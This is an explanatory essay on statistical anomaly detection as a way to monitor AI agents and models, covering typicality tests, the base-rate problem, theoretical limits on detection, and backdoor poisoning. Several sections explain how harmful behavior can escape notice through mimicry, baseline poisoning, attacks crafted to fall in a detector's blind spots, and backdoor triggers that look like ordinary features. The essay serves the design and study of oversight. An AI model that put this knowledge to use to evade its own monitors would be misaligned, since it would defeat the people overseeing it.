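# Flagging unusual AI behavior: how typicality-based anomaly detection works and what it misses

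## How monitors that flag unusual behavior work

Anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods that learn what is normal for a population and flag whatever lies far from it. Banks use it on card payments, factories on machines that may be wearing out, and security teams on logins and network traffic. Researchers now also apply it to AI models' training data, to the numbers inside a model while it computes, to models in public use, and to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. They hope that harmful behavior will look unusual, so that a monitor can catch it even if nobody anticipated it.

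*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. In its formal definition, normal behavior follows a probability distribution, and an anomaly is any item whose probability density under that distribution is below a cut-off. For most real systems nobody knows the distribution, so a monitor has to estimate it, or a stand-in for it, from examples.

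### The parts of a monitor

A monitor of this kind has four parts. The *reference population*, or baseline, is the examples from which it learns what is normal. The *features* are what it measures about each item, such as the number of tools an agent used or the order in which it used them. The *anomaly score* is a number that grows as an item departs from the reference population, and the *threshold* is the score above which the monitor raises an alert. *Typicality* is how well an item fits the reference population, so it falls as the anomaly score rises.

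*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent monitor for AI agents that uses 4,494 harmless agent runs as its reference population. The researchers turned each run into a graph, with points for the agent's steps and lines showing which steps provided input to others. They then trained a neural network to convert each graph into a list of numbers. Those lists fell into 150 clusters, each representing a recurring style of normal work. A new run's anomaly score is its squared distance from the center of the nearest cluster. For the threshold, the researchers chose a score that only about 1% of the harmless runs exceeded. When they replaced the 150 clusters with a single average, the monitor's detection rate fell by roughly a third.

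What a monitor flags depends on what it compares an item with. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a day below freezing, which is an anomaly in the Amazon but ordinary in Antarctica. A monitor that compares a system with its own past can detect a change, such as an agent that never sent email sending fifty today, but it misses an agent that has misbehaved since its first day. A monitor that compares a system with its peers, such as forty copies of the same customer-service agent, can flag a copy that behaves differently from the start, but it misses a fault that all forty share. The remaining option is to compare the system with a *trusted set*, a reference population that someone has checked and believes to be free of harmful items. The set is only as reliable as the checking, which takes work, and it becomes outdated as the system's legitimate tasks change.

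### Working without examples of harm

The older way to catch bad behavior is to describe it in advance, which requires someone to have seen the harm or at least imagined it. For example, a rule can forbid an agent to email anyone outside the company. Security software stores *signatures*, which are patterns left by known attacks. A classifier learns from labeled examples of good and bad behavior. *AgentGuard* (2026) presents a method of this kind for coding agents. It extracts recurring patterns from runs that reviewers have marked as failures and turns them into rules that apply only when the current instruction makes them relevant.

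Anomaly detectors are attractive mainly because they can learn from normal behavior alone. Ruff and colleagues note that examples of harm are often missing, and that the few that exist seldom cover all the forms harm can take. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) studies how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped human control. An expert interviewed for it called anomaly detection the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before.

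The same study reports from its interviews that, in computer security, signatures curated by people have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags. Test results are mixed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a large US military evaluation of signature detectors in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. *TRACE* (Johns, 2026) compared an intrusion detector trained only on harmless computer activity with a classifier trained on labeled attacks. The classifier did better on two of three datasets, so it makes sense to use good examples of the harm if they exist.

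Johns learned the baseline without attacks, but used a mixture of harmless and malicious activity to choose the threshold. Zhang and colleagues avoided using malicious activity for this step by fixing the share of harmless runs they were willing to flag. Even with this method, a monitor's designers need examples of harmful activity to measure how much of it the monitor catches.

### System calls and the sense of self

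*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) traces the use of anomaly detection against intruders to a 1987 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. She reasoned that exploiting a system's weaknesses means using it abnormally, so break-ins should show up in patterns of use. Most early systems built profiles of users, but in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built profiles of programs instead. They based their approach on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones without prior exposure to every germ.

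A program opens a file or starts another program by making a request to the operating system, known as a *system call*. Forrest and colleagues recorded only the order of these calls, ignoring details such as file names and timing. They monitored only programs that run with administrator privileges, because those can do the most damage and behave fairly consistently.

The procedure has two stages. The first takes a record of normal behavior and notes, for each call, which calls came one, two and three places later. The small example in the 1996 paper has eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit asks how much of some resource the program may use.) It yields this baseline:

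| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

The second stage checks a new run against the table. Suppose the fourth call is now open instead of mmap. Four pairs are not in the table: open followed by open three places later, read followed by open two places later, open followed by open one place later, and open followed by getrlimit two places later. A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs at this window size, so the anomaly score, which is the percentage of pairs that mismatch, is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

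Forrest and colleagues sent 112 specially made messages through the mail program sendmail, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. The baseline had only about 1,500 entries, and in a run of 10,000 calls almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000. Normal behavior varied much less than they had expected. When they checked other ordinary programs against the sendmail baseline, about 5% to 32% of the pairs were not in it.

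Forrest and colleagues then tested the method on attacks. With the longest window they tried, 11 calls, one successful break-in through sendmail gave 5.2% mismatches, and another gave between 1.7% and 5.3% over four runs. A successful attack on the printing program lpr gave 2.2%, and a third successful attack on sendmail gave only 0.3%. An innocent configuration mistake, in which two mail accounts forward to each other forever, gave 2.3%, slightly more than the lpr attack and much more than the third sendmail attack. The score measures how far a program departs from its usual behavior, not intent. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that the method would miss attacks during which the program makes only its usual calls, and intruders who log in under somebody else's account.

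These tests all used a trusted set made in the laboratory. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also tested live machines in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*. They recorded exact sequences of ten system calls and scored each new sequence by the number of positions in which it differed from its closest match in the baseline. In laboratory tests, this method flagged every attack they tried, along with failed attacks and error states. At a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they traced 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers over two weeks. A baseline of 700 jobs led to about one false alarm per 100 jobs, and a baseline of 1,400 jobs halved that rate. The false alarms they looked into had ordinary causes, such as a missing file, a shortcut that pointed to another file, or a print job too big for the disk. They had set the threshold so that the monitor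 would still catch the one printing attack they knew, so this method also relied on an example of harm.

Thirty years later, *AgentSpy* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. The tool runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. It does this because an agent's own log contains only what the agent reports about itself. Summaries of these recordings distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons, much as call sequences had distinguished sendmail from other programs.

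### Distance from the average

Flagging sequences that don't appear in the reference data works when normal behavior consists of a short list of sequences. When the data are numbers, a monitor needs a measure of distance. A common one is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from the reference mean, scaled by how much the reference data vary in each direction.

Suppose an agent's sessions average 10 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 3, and 1 email, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two counts are independent. A session with 12 calls and 5 emails is 2/3 of a standard deviation above the mean for calls and 4 standard deviations above it for emails. Its distance from the mean is √((2/3)² + 4²) = √16.44, or about 4.1, nearly all of it from the emails. If both counts followed a bell curve (small counts do so only roughly), about 1% of ordinary sessions would score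 above 3, so a threshold of 3 would be a reasonable start, and this session would trigger an alert.

Features are rarely independent, so the general formula is D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x is the list of measurements, μ is the list of means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If calls and emails tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.6, the same session scores about 4.5, because five emails are even more unusual when there are hardly any extra calls.

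A session with 10 calls and one email scores exactly 0, the most normal score possible, even if the email goes to the wrong person and contains the customer list. The monitor counts emails but has no access to who receives them. This is *mimicry*, harmful behavior that matches the norm on every feature the monitor measures. It can happen without the agent trying to evade the monitor.

Measuring more features can catch more problems, but it also gives ordinary sessions more ways to look unusual. A feature for unfamiliar recipients would catch this email, though not one that goes to a familiar recipient with the wrong attachment. With ten independent features that each follow a bell curve, over half of ordinary sessions would score above 3, and the threshold would have to rise to about 4.8 to bring false alarms back to 1%. A burst of five emails in an otherwise average session scores exactly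 4, so it would no longer be flagged.

### How often an alert is right

At a given threshold, a monitor's *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful items it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it is the *AUROC*. This area equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

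AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the email burst, which scored 4.1, and the misdirected email, which scored 0, were both harmful, and three harmless sessions scored 0.5, 1 and 2. With a threshold of 3, the monitor catches one of the two harmful sessions and raises no false alarms. Yet its AUROC is 0.5, no better than random guessing, because the harmful session has the higher score in only three of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless session.

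Whoever has to read the alerts cares most about *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on both rates and also on *prevalence*, or base rate, the share of all items that are harmful:

precision = (prevalence × true-positive rate) / (prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

If one session in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 sessions will include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 90 of those 100, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless sessions. About 8% of its 1,089 alerts will be correct.

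Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detectors. He imagined a modest office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are bad. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct, and he expected that the security officer would already have stopped paying attention. Improving the detection rate helps little. At the stricter false-positive rate, raising it from 70% to 100% increases the share of correct alerts from 58% to 66%. The published results he could find for anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. He acknowledged that his traffic figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot, because harmless events far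 outnumber harmful ones.

The argument also applies to newer results. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 99.3% for their agent monitor on a test set with 808 bad runs and 562 harmless ones. If only 0.1% of runs were bad and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, the formula would give a precision of about 9%.

An alert that is right one time in eleven may still be worth having if checking it takes little work and the harm it could catch is serious. Johns recommends treating an anomaly score as evidence for triage, not as proof that an attack has happened.

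### Three assumptions

Gates and Taylor listed nine assumptions that intrusion detection researchers had been making, mostly without testing them. Three matter for any monitor that learns from normal behavior: that its examples of normal behavior are sound, that harmful behavior is unusual, and that most unusual behavior is harmful.

An accurate baseline is hard to get. Gates and Taylor report that on one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. They made roughly 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. A monitor that used that day as its baseline would have treated scanning as normal. Hofmeyr and colleagues could vouch for their baseline for a printing program only because they knew of just one attack on the program and could see that it had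 not occurred. That check does not work for unknown attacks. Someone may also deliberately add bad examples to the baseline, which is called *poisoning*. Even a clean baseline does not stay accurate. According to Johns, a baseline that never changes falls behind legitimate changes in behavior, while one that takes in new data freely may absorb attacks.

Denning assumed that harmful activity is atypical, which was true of most of the attacks on sendmail but isn't guaranteed. Gates and Taylor cite work in which researchers found a detector's blind spots and altered attacks to fall within them. Johns concedes that an attack with the same attributes and structure as harmless activity may get a low score. The expert in *Signals in the Noise* who favored anomaly detection also said that a sufficiently advanced AI could make its behavior indistinguishable from legitimate activity.

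The claim that harmful behavior is atypical differs from its converse, that atypical behavior is mostly harmful. If the first is true, a monitor can have a high true-positive rate. The second concerns precision, the share of flagged behavior that is harmful, and Axelsson's arithmetic shows that precision can be very low even when the true-positive rate is excellent. According to *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (2018), virtually all detectors that work without labels look for outliers and assume that these are the anomalies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) recommends building test data from two separate processes, one normal and one not, so that researchers can measure how closely outliers and anomalies correspond. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats. If cats are the norm, a dog is a true anomaly, a LaPerm is a rare breed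 of cat, and a newly bred cat is a novelty that the norm should be updated to include. All three are improbable, and the same methods flag all three.

Gates and Taylor cite a 2005 study that sorted network anomalies into eight classes, only four of which were potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages, very large file transfers and sudden crowds of legitimate visitors. Despite two decades of research, very few anomaly detectors had come into wide use by then. Gates and Taylor think Denning's premise may have been right for a single computer in 1987 but did not hold for networks, where normal traffic varies too much. The normal behavior of an AI agent that debugs code in the morning and books flights in the afternoon also varies widely, so the agent is more like a network than like sendmail.

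## Theory: what a probability model can say about the unusual

Ruff and colleagues define anomalies by their low probability density. This fits the intuition that unusual things are improbable, but density is probability per unit of volume, so the chance of landing in a small region is the density there multiplied by the region's volume. A region can have a very high density and still be so small that almost nothing lands in it.

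### A peak where nothing lands

If a sample consists of 100 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r is its distance from the center, the point where every measurement is exactly average. The density is therefore highest at the center. But a sample's squared distance from the center is the sum of 100 squared measurements that average 1 each, so the sum is close to 100 and the distance is close to 10. About 95% of samples lie at a distance between 8.6 and 11.4.

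The density at the center is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at distance 10. Yet fewer than one sample in ten trillion comes within distance 5 of the center. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 10 has 2^100 times the volume of a ball of radius 5, which outweighs the lower density farther out.

Something similar happens with data that come in discrete steps. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices in a run and takes the usual option 60% of the time. The most probable single run has 100 usual choices, and it is 11 million times as probable as any particular run with 60. But there are so many more possible runs with about 60 usual choices that the agent will nearly always make between 50 and 70. A monitor that flags only improbable runs would rate 100 usual choices as the most normal run possible.

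### The typical set and a test based on it

Researchers noticed the problem in image models. A *generative model* is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data. Many such models can compute the density of a given item, called its likelihood. In 2018, Nalisnick and others reported that Glow, a generative model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 collection), assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its own training data. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned an all-black image the highest likelihood of any image tested, though it never generated an all-black image.

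Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that these images were like the center of the 100-dimensional bell curve. They proposed checking whether items belong to the model's *typical set*, a concept from information theory. The definition uses the *entropy* H, which is the average of −log p(x) over the whole distribution. A batch of N items is in the typical set if

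| (1/N) Σ −log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

A batch passes the test only if its average negative log-likelihood is within a small margin ε of the entropy. For a single item from the 100-dimensional bell curve, the left side simplifies to ½ × |100 − r²|. This gap is 0 at distance 10, 50 at the center, and below 10 for most ordinary samples. The test therefore flags items that are too probable as well as too improbable.

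To apply this to a neural network, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model and kept some normal data aside. They estimated the entropy by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. Then they drew many random batches from the data they had kept aside, computed each batch's gap from the entropy estimate, and set the threshold so that 99% of those gaps fell below it. A new batch of the same size triggers an alert if its gap exceeds the threshold. These are some of the results, as the share of foreign batches that the test flagged:

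| Model and training images | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters in many typefaces | 1% | 1% | 1% |

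The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of normal batches in these experiments. It detected the house numbers, provided that they came in batches. It failed with PixelCNN, another generative model, because the letters and the clothing had almost the same distribution of likelihoods. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR-10 photographs had an even smaller gap than new faces, so no threshold could have separated the two. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection, even with 150 images per batch.

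Batches help because averaging reduces noise. In the bell-curve example, an ordinary item's negative log-likelihood varies with a standard deviation of about 7, but the average over 25 items varies by only 1.4. If a foreign source shifts the average by 7, that is one standard deviation for a single item and five for a batch. This works only if the whole batch comes from the foreign source. If only one item in 25 does, the batch average moves by 0.28, a fifth of a standard deviation, and the item is harder to find than if the monitor had scored it alone. A monitor could gain from pooling all the sessions of one suspect account, but not from pooling a day's traffic that contains a single bad session.

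Nalisnick and colleagues note that the test cannot reliably detect a foreign source whose typical set lies inside the model's own. More varied normal data makes the model's typical set larger, so a foreign source's typical set can more easily fit inside it.

Typicality also depends on which summary of the data one checks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares two summaries of the bell-curve example, the distance from the center and the average of the measurements. The center has a very untypical distance, 0, but a perfectly typical average. Conversely, an item whose 100 measurements all equal 1 is exactly 10 from the center, so its gap is 0 and it passes the typicality test, even though its average is ten standard deviations too high.

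Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains the image results. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute them to models that estimate the densities wrongly. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the mismatch between typical sets and high-density regions, and think a likelihood test can fail even if the model is sound. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) points to the entropy of the foreign data. Simple, uniform images have low entropy, which can raise their average likelihood above that of the training data. The paper proves that increasing the foreign data's entropy can improve detection, and confirms this on ten pairs of datasets.

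### The same items on a different scale

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better density estimates alone would not solve the problem, because density depends on how the data is represented. Stretching part of a scale spreads out the items there and lowers their density, while squeezing it raises their density. In one dimension, the new density is the old density divided by the absolute value of the transformation's slope.

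Suppose an agent's sessions last 10 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short sessions are the most common. The density of a session of t minutes is 0.1 × e^(−t/10). One engineer records the duration in minutes. Another records its natural logarithm, a routine step with data of this shape, and this multiplies the density by t. A third records the percentile, meaning the share of sessions that are shorter. All three know the true distribution exactly, and each can work out the others' numbers from their own. They score a 2-second session and a 50-minute session as follows:

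| Scale | Density, 2 seconds | Density, 50 minutes | Typicality gap, 2 seconds | Typicality gap, 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.0997 | 0.0007 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Logarithm of minutes | 0.0033 | 0.0337 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Percentile | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 50-minute session is more unusual than the 2-second session when length is measured in minutes, but less unusual when it is measured in logarithms. In percentiles, every session has the same density, so none is more unusual than any other. If the first two engineers each flag the 1% of sessions with the lowest density, the one using minutes flags everything over 46 minutes, and the one using logarithms flags everything under about 5 seconds or over about 66 minutes.

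The typicality test doesn't escape the problem. It uses the same densities, and its ranking of the two sessions reverses in the same way.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this holds in general. For almost any ranking of items, some reversible change of scale produces densities that match it. With two or more features, a reversible change can even swap the densities of a normal item and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly the same. So even if the features follow a bell curve, the items far out on it may not be the anomalies.

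They also give an example with colored pixels, without any rescaling. Most of the pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and fewer still are a particular dark gray. To a person, the white ones stand out. But the white pixels occupy a range of colors a thousand times smaller than the black ones do, so their density is just as high. Both the density cut-off and the typicality test flag the dark gray pixels but not the white ones.

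### Replies, and work since 2025

One possible reply is to carry the original measure of distance over to the new coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the peaks of a density then stay where they are. In the session example, the second engineer would still use minutes to measure how spread out the sessions are, even after taking logarithms. The engineers would then agree on where the peak is, but its location would still depend on the choice of minutes.

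Another reply is to compare two densities. The stretching affects both equally, so it cancels out of their ratio, as *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) explains for physics data. Suppose the engineers are worried about runaway sessions, which also follow an exponential distribution but last 50 minutes on average. A 50-minute session is then 11 times as likely among runaway sessions as among normal ones, and a 2-second session is only 0.2 times as likely. These ratios are the same in minutes, logarithms and percentiles. Le Lan and Dinh recommend this approach, but it requires a guess about what the anomalies look like. If the engineers were instead worried about automated sessions that last a few seconds, the 2-second session would have the higher ratio.

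Li and colleagues show that a model can describe normal data worse and still detect foreign items better. In their example, normal items follow a bell curve centered at 0, and foreign items follow one centered at 2. A model that describes the normal items perfectly ranks new items by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centered very far to the left of 0 describes the normal items terribly, but it ranks new items by how far right they are, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. It does better only because its center happens to be on the opposite side of the normal items from the foreign ones, and normal data alone could not have shown which side that was.

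They found the same tension in real image data. As they made a model of an image classifier's internal features less accurate, by replacing its measured covariances with a generic one, the model became steadily better at detecting foreign images. The Mahalanobis distance uses the accurate version. The difficulty remained with newer generative models. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs detected pictures of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures.

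*Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps* (2025), which looks for errors in cosmological models, still defends density as an anomaly score. It concedes that no score is optimal if nobody can say what the anomaly looks like, but argues that a generic score is then the only option and that density is the most direct one. This is reasonable if the measurements already have a physical meaning and any misfit is worth investigating.

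The image paradox may also matter less for the features many monitors use. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the paradox is rare in tables of measurements, and a table of session statistics is closer to those than to photographs. The problem of scale remains, because it can occur with a single feature.

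Researchers still use both likelihood and the typicality test. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes both in its comparison of detectors for brain recordings. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures a form of typicality on features from a large pretrained model instead of on raw data, so the pretrained model largely determines which differences affect the score.

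### What can be learned from normal examples alone

Theorists have also studied whether any algorithm, with any score, could learn to recognize foreign items after seeing only normal ones, a task known as *out-of-distribution detection*. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider families of situations, where each situation has a normal source and a foreign source. They call detection learnable for a family if some algorithm approaches the best achievable error in every situation as the number of normal examples grows.

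If the possible situations are unrestricted, detection is not learnable. The main obstacle is overlap between the normal and foreign sources. When both can produce the same item, the best verdict depends on how common the foreign source is and how often it produces that item, and normal examples contain no information about either. Detection is still not learnable if performance is measured by AUROC instead of error.

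Even without overlap, Fang and colleagues show that detection with standard fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If there are finitely many possible normal sources and the inputs are bounded, learnability instead requires a single rule that comes close to the best possible performance both at accepting the normal items and at rejecting every foreign source that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

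*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves a "no free lunch" theorem about this difficulty. Suppose there are 3,000 possible items, of which 2,000 are normal and 1,000 foreign, and any such division is possible. An algorithm sees 1,000 different normal items. The remaining 2,000 are half normal and half foreign, and nothing in the examples indicates which are which. If the algorithm accepts them all, it misses every foreign item, and if it flags them all, it raises false alarms on half of all normal items.

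The lowest error it can guarantee is therefore the prevalence of foreign items or half the share of normal ones, whichever is smaller. If 1% of items are foreign, that error is 1%, which a monitor that never raises an alert also achieves. The argument holds for any number of examples, as long as the set of possible items is large enough. Replacing single items with small regions extends it to smooth distributions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had already proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign sources matter.

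Detection becomes learnable under the right assumption, the simplest being that a gap of known size separates everything the normal source can produce from everything the foreign source can. An algorithm can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a normal example and flag the rest. It never accepts a foreign item, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects examples. If the normal items also fit in a region of known size, we can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, though the number may be impractically large. For example, if the gap is a tenth of each feature's range, covering the range takes on the order of 100 examples with two features and 10 billion with ten.

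Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results without a gap if the sources don't overlap and the density of one of them changes no faster than a known rate. They also consider the case where normal items fill a region without dents or holes and are not concentrated on its edge. An algorithm can then accept everything that lies between its examples, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. All of these results assume no overlap, and mimicry breaks that assumption.

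These are worst-case results, in which the algorithm has to succeed even if an opponent picks the situation. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks partly because benchmarks have no such opponent, but a monitor that looks for deliberate misuse may face one.

### Choosing features means choosing which differences matter

Every new item differs from all earlier ones in some way, so a monitor has to ignore most differences. Li and colleagues imagine a set of images covering 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model of breeds will rate almost any dog as far more unusual than any cat. To detect images that show neither animal, the model should record only "dog" or "cat". Even with the same images and method, the monitor's usefulness depends on how finely the model divides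 the data.

A network's features reflect the task it was trained on, which can limit their use for detecting anomalies. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance on its internal features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had never required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats. In larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the images to be detected, and the best features for one set of such images made detection worse on others.

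The designers of a monitor for AI agents make such choices even when they only count things. If they record a session's length in minutes, one and two minutes are as far apart as 59 and 60, but if they record the logarithm, one and two are as far apart as 30 and 60. The right choice depends on what harmful sessions look like, so the designers can't determine it from normal sessions alone.

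## Theory: proofs that harmful behavior can look statistically normal

Even if a monitor's designers knew exactly what harmful sessions look like and chose the best features and detector for them, the monitor could still miss some harm, because harmful and harmless sessions may overlap on everything it measures. A short inequality bounds how well any detector can do.

### A limit on every detector

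The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. Suppose an AI sends no email in 50% of harmless sessions, one in 30% and two or more in 20%, and that the shares for harmful sessions are 40%, 30% and 30%. Two or more emails are then 10 percentage points more likely in a harmful session. No other event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.1.

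Let P be the distribution of harmless items on the measured features, Q the distribution of harmful items, and A the set of items that a detector flags. Then

true-positive rate − false-positive rate = Q(A) − P(A)

≤ the largest value of |Q(S) − P(S)| over all sets S = TV(P, Q)

A detector that makes some decisions at random is a mixture of detectors with fixed sets, so the bound holds for it too. Hu and Wang (2026) prove the bound for monitors of AI agents in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* and stress that it applies no matter how powerful the monitor is.

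If the distance is 0.1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, a monitor can catch at most 11% of harmful sessions. If one session in a thousand is harmful, at most about 1% of its alerts will be correct. The email monitor catches only 1.5% of harmful sessions, because to flag only 1% of harmless ones it has to pick at random one in twenty of the sessions with two or more emails. A monitor can get close to 11% only if about a tenth of harmful sessions contain behavior that almost never appears in harmless ones.

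The distance also limits the AUROC to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 at a distance of 0.1. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives this bound for detectors of machine-written text and constructs a case that reaches it.

The bound depends on which features are measured, so measuring different ones can raise it. Hu and Wang studied harm that arises only when messages from several agents are combined, though each message looks ordinary on its own. A trained detector applied to one message at a time had an AUROC of about 0.5, and joining the messages into one longer text did not help. Scoring whether the messages fit together into a single object raised the AUROC to 1.

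Pooling can help here, as it does in the typicality test. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows when a detector judges many samples from the same source together. In the email example, an account with 400 independent harmless sessions will have about 80 with two or more emails, and an account with 400 harmful sessions will have about 120. Flagging accounts with at least 100 such sessions catches about 99% of the harmful accounts and fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. But if the distance for a single session is exactly 0, pooling doesn't increase it.

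In these terms, mimicry means a distance close to 0 on the measured features. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the idea to describe intruders who disguise their activity as a program's normal behavior.

A large distance means some detector would work, but one that looks for unusual items may not. Suppose every harmful session has exactly 10 tool calls and one email, the averages in the earlier example. About 5% of harmless sessions have the same counts, so the distance is 0.95, and a detector designed for this harm could catch every harmful session with a 5% false positive rate. A monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance would give all these sessions a score of 0 and catch none of them.

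### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior planted in a model, and its *trigger* is the input feature that activates it. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training examples, so that the model learns to link the trigger to an output they choose. Many defenses treat the poisoned examples as outliers and try to remove them.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They made hats a trigger for the label "cat" using plausible-looking, correctly labeled images. Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on ImageNet label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers make a CIFAR-10 model answer "deer". A method that flags hats because they are rare and influential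 would flag many legitimate features for the same reason.

Statisticians who work with contaminated data get their guarantees by assuming something about the clean data, for instance that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense must rest on some assumption, and they identify four in existing work:

| Assumption | When it fails |
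|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal features (spectral signatures and similar filters rely on this) | The attacker anticipates the defense and makes the examples overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels and teach the model something useful |
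| Features that many examples share are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs features that only a few examples have |

They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain in average performance from one more such training example. For example, one more photograph of a rare dog breed improves performance on that breed a lot, while one more photograph with grass in it hardly changes performance on photographs with grass.

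The assumption is plausible because an effective backdoor has to be strong at some point. The model doesn't respond to the trigger as the attacker wants when trained on none of the poisoned examples, but does when trained on all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defense would have no reason to target the attacker's first.

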